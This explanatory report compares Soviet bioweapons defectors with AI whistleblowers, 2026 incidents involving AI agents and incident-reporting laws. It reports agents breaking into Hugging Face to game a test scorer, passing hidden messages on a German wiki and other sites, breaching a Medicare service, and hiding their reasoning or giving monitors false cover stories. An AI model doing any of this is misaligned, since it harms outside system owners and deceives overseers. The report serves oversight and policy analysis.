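Vladimir Pasechnik ran a leading institute of Biopreparat, which developed Soviet biological weapons under cover of civilian research. He defected to Britain in late October 1989. He described a network of secret laboratories where several thousand scientists and technicians worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox, according to the Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*. Newsweek's 1993 article *Planning a Plague* reports that he said a project to make an antibiotic-resistant plague had begun in 1984 and was a top priority in Biopreparat's five-year plan.

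Britain quietly shared this with the United States. The Berlin Wall fell about two weeks after Pasechnik defected, and President Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in early December. Both governments wanted Gorbachev to accept a united Germany and sign arms treaties, and a public accusation might have strengthened his opponents in the Soviet military. Britain and the United States protested privately in the spring of 1990, and Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher each raised the matter with Gorbachev that June.

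In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites, including Pasechnik's old institute. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, was among the hosts. *Biohazard* (1999), his memoir with Handelman, describes how the Soviet side hid evidence and used up the visitors' time with long meals and speeches. That December Alibek joined a return visit to American sites. He had believed the United States had a secret programme like his own, but he found no sign of one.

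Alibek defected to the United States in 1992. In *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, Alibek (1998) told Congress that he had developed biological weapons for nearly twenty years and that Biopreparat had employed more than half of the programme's staff. Saxon (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected*, writes that Alibek's account confirmed Pasechnik's. The two accounts were much harder to disbelieve than one would have been, because both men were senior and had left separately, three years apart.

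The defectors had no first-hand knowledge of events after they left. Alibek later claimed that Russia had never dismantled the programme, and asked why it would not open its military sites if the work there was defensive, as RFE/RL reported. The question was reasonable, but by then he was inferring from the outside.

### What the private protest gained and cost

The private approach got Western experts into Soviet laboratories within about eight months, whereas the public accusation over Sverdlovsk in 1980 had produced only a denial. Privacy let Gorbachev permit the visits without admitting anything to his generals or the world, and it didn't disrupt the talks on Germany and arms control.

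It also let the Soviet side keep lying with few consequences. The hosts had time to prepare the sites, and the visitors could not appeal to public opinion when the answers made no sense. Moscow had no international inspectors to answer to and had to satisfy only two governments, both of which badly wanted Gorbachev to succeed.

London and Washington did not share Pasechnik's evidence with the other members of the convention. When the members met in September 1991 to review the treaty and discuss how to verify it, the two governments had known for nearly two years that one of its founding members was breaking it on a huge scale. His evidence would have been the best argument for inspections at that meeting.

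The Spectator wrote in January 1993 that the British press had never before mentioned Pasechnik's name. By then Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged the programme and given an assurance that it had ended, as The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001) notes, so the public heard Pasechnik's story only after Russia had said the programme was over. Alibek's story came out even later. In 1998, six years after he defected, he told the New York Times that the Soviet Union had kept "hundreds of tons" of anthrax ready for missiles, according to CBS News' *Defector*.

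Silence was easier to justify in 1990 than at the review conference in September 1991. By then Germany was united, the two powers had signed their main treaty on nuclear missiles, and a coup against Gorbachev had failed. The January visitors had also seen enough to know that their hosts were deceiving them. Publicity might still have achieved nothing. The Spectator reported signs that officials were disobeying even Yeltsin's order to stop the work, and the United States rejected binding inspections in 2001, even though it already knew everything that Pasechnik and Alibek had to tell.

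### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Employees who speak out about an American AI company may lose a lot of money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade those who signed it from revealing that it existed.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign a promise not to criticize the company. The news site Vox reported the terms that May and then published the documents containing them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known of the threat to people's shares. Within days, the company told former employees that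 it would not take their shares and released most of them from the promise.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reported that they wanted to raise concerns internally and with the public without fear of retaliation. They asked companies to stop banning criticism and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who goes public after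 the other channels have failed.

The letter was mostly about the freedom to speak, but an incident became public at about the same time. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, then unreleased, in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. According to a letter to Altman from the American legislators Warren and Trahan, Microsoft denied this until a former OpenAI employee spoke out. The test is not known to have hurt anyone. Outsiders could hardly have detected the breach of procedure, which stayed hidden for well over a year.

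In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, and asked it to investigate OpenAI's earlier non-disclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). Senators also questioned OpenAI. In one letter, Senator Schatz's office pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers and asked whether OpenAI did the same.

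### Warnings and dismissals in 2026

Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is a warning to remaining staff.

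The same difficulty arose that autumn, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been a contact for METR, an independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. The company suspected a leak of model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

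OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, but the deleted messages might have shown whether the researchers or the company was right.

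*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October about the firings. The letter cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the report, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The legislators, who learned of the reported warnings from the newspaper, complained that OpenAI had left them out when it answered their earlier questions in August.

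Employees of AI companies keep talking to reporters, so Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, goes slightly too far in concluding that the companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. In November more than two dozen people told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that many employees thought were too dangerous to release. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false "cover story" to the people monitoring them (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The number of sources makes the general picture credible, but they were anonymous, and the article gives no date, model name or log with which to investigate a particular incident.

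A named person can have more effect while disclosing less new information. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September over fears that AI was getting out of control. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that sources told the news site Semafor his resignation was a main motive for a bipartisan safety bill that senators were negotiating. Coxon's warning was easier to believe because it followed a summer of publicly known attacks by AI agents.

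### What the law protects

The table compares four laws and proposals that matter most to employees of frontier developers.

| Law | Status | Whom it protects | What they may report | Does it protect telling the press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | No |
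| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Yes, under certain conditions |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill, sent to a Senate committee in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Security flaws, breaches of federal law, and failures to deal with serious dangers from AI | No |
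| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | In force since 2002 | Employees of listed companies | Suspected fraud against shareholders | No |

SB 53, California's 2025 law on the safety of frontier AI models, protects employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that escaped from a test and did no harm might not meet that standard, but an employee could still report that the company had illegally failed to notify the state. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each person who reports through it a monthly update on the company's response.

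*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) explains that late amendments narrowed the group of people SB 53 protects. A network engineer who notices a model sending strange traffic probably isn't responsible for managing catastrophic risk, and so probably isn't covered. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer for telling a government agency about a suspected crime or breach of the rules, but not for reporting a danger that broke no rule.

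European law gives employees the most freedom to go to the press. The EU's whistleblower directive lets them go public if the authorities have received a report and failed to act within three months (six in some cases), or if there is an imminent danger to the public. The directive does not cover classified information. In November 2025 the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, opened an online tool through which people can report breaches anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions. Someone in San Francisco can use the tool too, but if they were fired for it, a European court could do little to get them their job back.

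The U.S. Senate's bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would fill some of these gaps. It covers security flaws and other failures as well as crimes, and has Republican and Democratic sponsors. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. As of June 2026, Legisletter had recorded no action on the bill since its referral to committee. Twenty-two groups had written to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to widen the proposals.

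Sarbanes-Oxley now matters to Anthropic's staff because the company has listed its shares. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a newspaper. The Act protects only employees who report to the people it lists, and reporters are not among them. An American employee who wants legal protection therefore has to report to officials, who may keep the matter confidential. A confidential report serves a regulator well enough, but it doesn't create a focusing event.

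### Do leaks make long concealment impossible?

Research on corporate fraud gives limited support to the common claim that large organisations can't keep secrets. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the frauds revealed by someone outside the company's management, employees revealed about 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Journalists, other regulators and other outsiders revealed most of these cases.

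In 82% of the cases where the name of the employee who exposed a fraud was known, the employee claimed to have lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed. Financial rewards clearly encouraged employees to come forward. In health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. No comparable reward exists for reporting an AI accident, unless the case also involves cheating investors or the government.

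These figures cover only the frauds that came out. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same economists, estimates the rest using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. All of Andersen's clients had to hire new auditors, who closely examined the old accounts whether or not anyone suspected a problem. From the extra frauds this exposed, the study estimates that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. Accidents differ from fraud, since they may leave victims and the people who know of them may have done nothing wrong. But the estimate is still a reason not to assume that everything leaks, especially near misses.

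A secret is much more likely to come out if many people know it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. A secret shared by 100 people has a 99% chance of coming out within five years, compared with about 40% for one shared by ten. If fear or money cuts each person's yearly chance to 0.1%, even the secret shared by 100 people has only a 39% chance of coming out in that time. Real people don't act independently, because one person's disclosure encourages others to speak and a dismissal discourages them.

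Biopreparat shows how low the rate of insider disclosure can be. It started in the mid-1970s, and no insider gave the West a full account of it until Pasechnik did some fifteen years later. If about 5,000 people worked there, that is one full account per 75,000 person-years of work. This is close to a worst case for disclosure, because Soviet scientists could seldom travel and faced the KGB. OpenAI's 2023 security breach is a better guide to disclosure at an AI company. A newspaper reported it fifteen months after executives told the staff.

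AI developers can restrict information more tightly than that. A company may limit its most capable internal model to a small team, partly for the good reason that foreign spies want to steal it. Members of that team are likely to own valuable shares, which could lose value if an accident embarrassed the company. A stock market listing can therefore discourage employees from speaking, but it also lets them sell their shares, after which they have less to lose by speaking.

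Whistleblowers whose work is for the armed forces or intelligence agencies also risk prison. An employee with a security clearance can lawfully report a concern to an inspector general or certain committees of Congress. Telling a journalist could be a crime, and losing the clearance would end many careers even without a prosecution.

AI agents may also reduce the number of human witnesses. Twenty engineers who worked through a weekend on a failed experiment would all remember it, but if agents did the work and a monitoring program stopped it, perhaps two people would read the alert. One employee could copy the agents' detailed logs, which would be better evidence than anyone's memory. But the company controls who can open the logs and how long it keeps them. And if Mills's sources are right about false cover stories, a log may not show what the model was really doing.

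An AI agent might raise the alarm itself. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed journalists or the authorities when it was told to act boldly, had the tools to do so and found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. Anthropic warned that a model acting on incomplete or misleading information could accuse innocent people, and did not present the behavior as a safeguard.

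## The AI agent incidents of 2026: who knew what, and when

In OpenAI's worst incident of 2026, about 1,200 AI agents exchanged messages without permission, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. None of them alerted a human, as Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed out in a letter to the company. In most of that year's incidents, people took weeks or months to discover what AI agents had done.

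Four episodes left enough evidence to establish what each side knew and when. In each, agents working on tests or research tasks entered or altered other people's computer systems without the owners' permission. Three episodes involved only OpenAI, and the fourth involved four developers. After July, journalists, legislators and volunteers scrutinized OpenAI the most, so this count doesn't prove that its agents misbehaved more than other developers' agents.

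### Hugging Face, July

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The company's security software detected the intrusion, and its staff used an AI model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) disclosed the attack on 16 July. By then the company knew that AI agents had carried it out, but not whose agents they were. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

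On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity in its network. The next day, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August, staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had saved. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might soon have traced the break-in to OpenAI themselves. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

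OpenAI therefore learned of the break-in after nine days, told the victim that same day and told the public the next day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a similar figure from the Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI's employees had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, one team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July they repaired the affected server, and testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who dealt with the July alert did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant. The company conceded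 that, with hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

How long OpenAI took to disclose the break-in depends on what counts as knowing. It announced the break-in a day after connecting it to its own agents, but eight weeks after its staff first saw agents getting onto the internet. The attack had not yet happened in May, so OpenAI could not have been hiding it then, but a public warning in May or June that agents were getting out of its test environments would have given other companies a reason to check their defences.

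### The German wiki, May to September

DseWiki is a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). From May, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to pass messages to one another. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, found the edits in late August. Reuters reported the discovery on 4 September in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

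It is unclear when OpenAI first knew about the wiki. Two people told Reuters that officials had learned of it some weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. The researchers think OpenAI knew by June, according to a letter to the company from Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator. Their evidence is circumstantial. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. An employee could have seen the pages without telling anyone senior. OpenAI's statement gave no date.

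OpenAI called the episode misalignment, meaning that an AI system fails to follow people's intentions, and said it resembled cases the company had already disclosed. It added that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. The lack of a standard may explain some hesitation over telling the public, but it hardly explains why OpenAI said nothing to the people whose site its agents had taken over. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki, said the company had not been in touch, although the wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. Satter and Seetharaman published Leitner's remarks on 9 September in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*.

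Four people also told Reuters that some investigators at OpenAI had wanted to look more widely for similar activity, but that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. If the four people are right, the company was avoiding finding out more, as well as withholding what it already knew.

The European Commission may have known before the public did. On 7 September it confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived.

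### The Medicare portal, June to September

On 19 June, between 4 and 5 a.m. in Canberra (still 18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no sign that the agent saw patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at its public address for reporting security flaws. Nobody there read the email until the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September.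 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard of the incident nine days after the email arrived, and he announced it on 23 September.

OpenAI apologised on 29 September. It said it had waited because it needed time to investigate and wanted to give the government a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). It accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

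In July, OpenAI had published what it called preliminary findings on Hugging Face within a day of discovering its own role. That attack was far more serious than the Australian break-in, which may be why OpenAI moved faster. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, whereas nobody in Australia had noticed a break-in. A company that weighed the risk of exposure, as in economists' models of disclosure, would have behaved the same way.

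OpenAI also decided by itself which incidents were serious enough to report. It told Australia about break-ins at two state agencies but judged that a fourth case, at the national health statistics institute, fell below its threshold because the agent's access "seemed consistent with public access".

The Australian government caused some of the delay in telling the public. Thirteen days passed between OpenAI's email and Albanese's announcement, and government staff worried that the company would publish before the government was ready. The government had good reason to check the report and fix the flaw before drawing attention to it.

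### One fault at Irregular, four announcements

Irregular is a security firm that tests how well AI models can hack. In some of its tests in May, a fault left the models connected to the internet, and they attacked real organisations. Irregular says it told the models' developers in late July.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had compromised three organisations, but did not name them. It blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular over internet access. OpenAI blamed a mistake in setting up the test, and said its model had attacked a website that shared a name with the intended target. By 7 August, Meta had also confirmed it was affected. That day, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular would not say whether the fault had affected other clients.

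The issue had affected at least one more developer. On 18 September, Bloomberg reported that Google had confirmed that its Gemini model inadvertently broke into three companies' systems during the May tests. Irregular then said that the incidents at all four developers were the same issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). For the previous six weeks, outsiders could not tell Google from a developer that had nothing to report, the situation Dye described for investors.

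The four developers are useful to compare because they had the same problem and heard about it from the same firm at about the same time. That problem explains the break-ins, but it doesn't explain why Google's became public seven weeks after Anthropic's. Google may have needed longer to investigate, or it may have preferred to wait until a journalist asked.

The staggered announcements also gave the public the false impression that the incidents were a string of separate breakouts. Constantin points out that four developers independently losing control of their models would be evidence of what the models can do, while one badly configured test is mostly a failure to manage a supplier.

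### Failing to notice and deciding not to tell

The table counts the Hugging Face episode from 11 July, when the agents first got into the company's systems. The Medicare dates are Australian.

| Episode | Incident | Developer learned | Victim told | Public learned | Detection lag | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July (of the attack itself, 16 July) | 9 days | Victim: same day. Public: 1 day |
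| German wiki | From May | Disputed: by June, or weeks before September | Not by 9 September | 4 September | Unknown | Public: some weeks, or more than two months |
| Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Up to 54 days | Victim: at least 29 days. Public: at least 42 days |
| Irregular (Anthropic) | May | Late July | Not known | End of July | Two to three months | Public: under two weeks |
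| Irregular (OpenAI and Meta) | May | Late July | Not known | By 7 August | Two to three months | Public: under three weeks |
| Irregular (Google) | May | Late July | Not known | 18 September | Two to three months | Public: seven to eight weeks |

Developers usually took longer to notice an incident than to disclose it, in the cases where both delays are known, so faster disclosure alone would usually have left most of the delay in place. If OpenAI had emailed the Australian government on 12 August, by which date it had recorded the Medicare break-in, the government would still have learned of it almost eight weeks late.

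But a company partly chooses how much it notices. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching its old records, which it began doing only after the Hugging Face attack. Casar asked about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, and complained on 2 September that OpenAI had not confirmed or denied them in any document. If the reports are true, some of OpenAI's apparent ignorance resulted from a decision to disconnect monitoring.

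The wiki incident is the clearest case of a decision not to disclose. According to Reuters, OpenAI knew about it for weeks and told neither the public nor the site's operator. Thomas Larsen, who helped write the researchers' report, told Axios that the company should have reported it immediately (*Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026).

During those weeks OpenAI warned in general terms about the same kind of behaviour. When it released its Astra model in early September, it disclosed that the model sometimes tried to evade oversight. Stan (2026) argues in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that the company was publishing categories of risk while withholding specific instances. Researchers can use a general warning, but a website owner wouldn't know from it to check their site for damage.

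Some of OpenAI's statements were also accurate but incomplete. On 28 July the company reported that agents had used four accounts on four other services in the Hugging Face attack, and a few more during other tests. It added that it had found no other activity as serious or as large as the attack. It repeated this in September when asked about the wiki and similar sites. The statement could be true no matter how many smaller incidents OpenAI knew about.

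### How the incidents came out

The attack on Hugging Face became public because the company had a capable security team and chose to disclose the attack before it knew who was responsible. Few victims are so well prepared. Services Australia, a large government agency, did not know about the Medicare break-in for 12 weeks, and found out only because OpenAI wrote to it.

Von Arx and Byrd recognised the edits on DseWiki as the work of agents because the edits were fast and focused on the kind of technical questions developers use in tests. The two had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs pointed to a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses.

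Within hours of the Reuters report, volunteers began searching for more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and had it look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Others found messages on a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up for a high school class, and on the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, counted 18 more sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify all of them, and Axios noted that nobody had traced most of the new sites to any company.

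"We have no idea how much is out there," Von Arx told Reuters. Biologists face the same problem when counting animals, and estimate the total from the overlap between two separate searches. If 12 sites had appeared on both the list of 18 and the list of 23 (the 12 is an invented figure), this method would suggest about 35 sites in all (18 times 23, divided by 12). The true total would probably be higher, because the searchers mostly started from the same clues and so tended to find the same sites.

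The information came from Irregular, a supplier that worked for several developers. Such a firm can spot a shared fault that each client would mistake for an isolated one. But Irregular told its clients and not the public, who depended on four companies and the press for the full story.

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to search for other victims, and that search uncovered the Medicare break-in. Von Arx and Byrd began looking for stray agents after the attack had become front-page news, and Irregular told its clients about the May tests within days of OpenAI's admission, but the Hugging Face case is not known to have prompted either. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it, at least the Medicare break-in might still be secret.

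### The limits on outside investigators

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the Hugging Face attack but limited the period they could investigate. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Casar gives an earlier starting date, 26 June. On either account, the researchers could not study the first messages between agents in May or anything after 13 July.

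OpenAI did give the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning, and METR called this an "excellent precedent". METR also said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce answers to their test, and were mainly trying to learn how it was scored so that they could fool the scorer. Most earlier accounts, including OpenAI's first statement, had said the purpose of the attack was to steal the answers.

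David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they investigate, because they depend on them for future access. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the arrangement to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and investigators get a few days to read thousands of pages of logs.

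The restriction on dates did the most to limit what the public could learn about hidden incidents. The investigators could check OpenAI's account of the period they were shown, but not whether similar incidents had happened in other months. METR listed whether the attack was "part of a broader pattern" as an open question.

### Incidents that leave no outside trace

An anonymous OpenAI employee told Time that from outside the company the Hugging Face attack looked like a big warning shot, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Blumenthal quoted the remark in his letter and asked for a full list of incidents. The remark doesn't indicate how many there were or how serious they were, but later disclosures support it. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from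 the previous six months. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) says these were the first reports under the new framework. The Decoder reported in July that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

All four episodes above became public at least partly because the agents had reached computers that belonged to someone else. But in one part of the Hugging Face incident, between 13 and 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers. OpenAI said this did not affect its customers or products. There was no outside victim to detect the attack, and it fell outside the period that METR and Redwood examined. The public knows of it because OpenAI described it in the report it had already promised to publish on the Hugging Face attack.

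An incident is most likely to stay hidden if it happens entirely on the developer's machines and harms no customer. An agent might falsify the results of an internal safety test, copy a model to another server in the same building, or try to break out and fail (a near miss). The only evidence would be the developer's logs and the memories of a few employees.

Even when an incident leaves traces outside the developer's own systems, people may not connect it to the developer. The agents on DseWiki were easy to connect with OpenAI because they used its name. If they had chosen random usernames and posted a few dozen messages instead of thousands, the wiki's operator would probably have taken them for spam.

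Better containment is clearly worth having, but it will make incidents harder for outsiders to discover. OpenAI told Australia that it had blocked live internet access in the research environments involved, so agents there see only stored copies of web pages. This prevents an agent from breaking into Medicare, but also from leaving 15,000 edits on a public website where a researcher could find them. If other developers do the same, fewer incidents will hurt outsiders, but the developer alone will know about a larger share of those that still occur.

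The developer may miss some of them too. Much of what OpenAI and its outside investigators learned about the July attack came from the models' written reasoning. According to Nolan, OpenAI found in tests that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

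## What AI reporting laws require: confidential reports and public disclosure

When only the developer knows about an incident, outsiders won't hear of it unless the developer chooses to tell them or a law requires it to. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report incidents to officials, but none of these laws requires a developer to tell the public or the people whose computers its model broke into.

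### Who must report, to whom and how fast

The California, New York and Illinois laws share a template. According to Cal OES, California's emergency office, the governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and then rewrote it to match California's law. The governor signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the third law built on the same core.

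All three apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a hundred trillion trillion). A developer counts as "large" if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. California and New York use the same threshold, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

The EU AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 55 covers developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most powerful ones. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how these developers can comply. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

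| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What is published | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation, large developers only | January 2026 |
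| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, large developers only | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | Anonymised annual summary from 2029; redacted audit reports | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, large developers only | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
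| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office | Nothing required | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities, or the AI Office if the system runs on the provider's own general-purpose model | Nothing required | Administrative fines | August 2026, but most high-risk rules wait until December 2027 or August 2028 |

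When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. California's reporting section, which the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces, allows 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. A company that is still deciding whether an event qualifies can argue that it has not discovered one. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) closes much of this gap by starting the period once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August and told Australia on 10 September. If the break-in had qualified as a critical safety incident, California's deadline would have fallen on about 27 August and New York's on about 15 August.

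Article 55 prohibits undue delay but sets no number of days. A court could find that six months was undue delay, but it would be hard to punish a delay of three weeks. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) go a little too far in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* when they argue that a duty without a stated period has no point at which anyone can breach it. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

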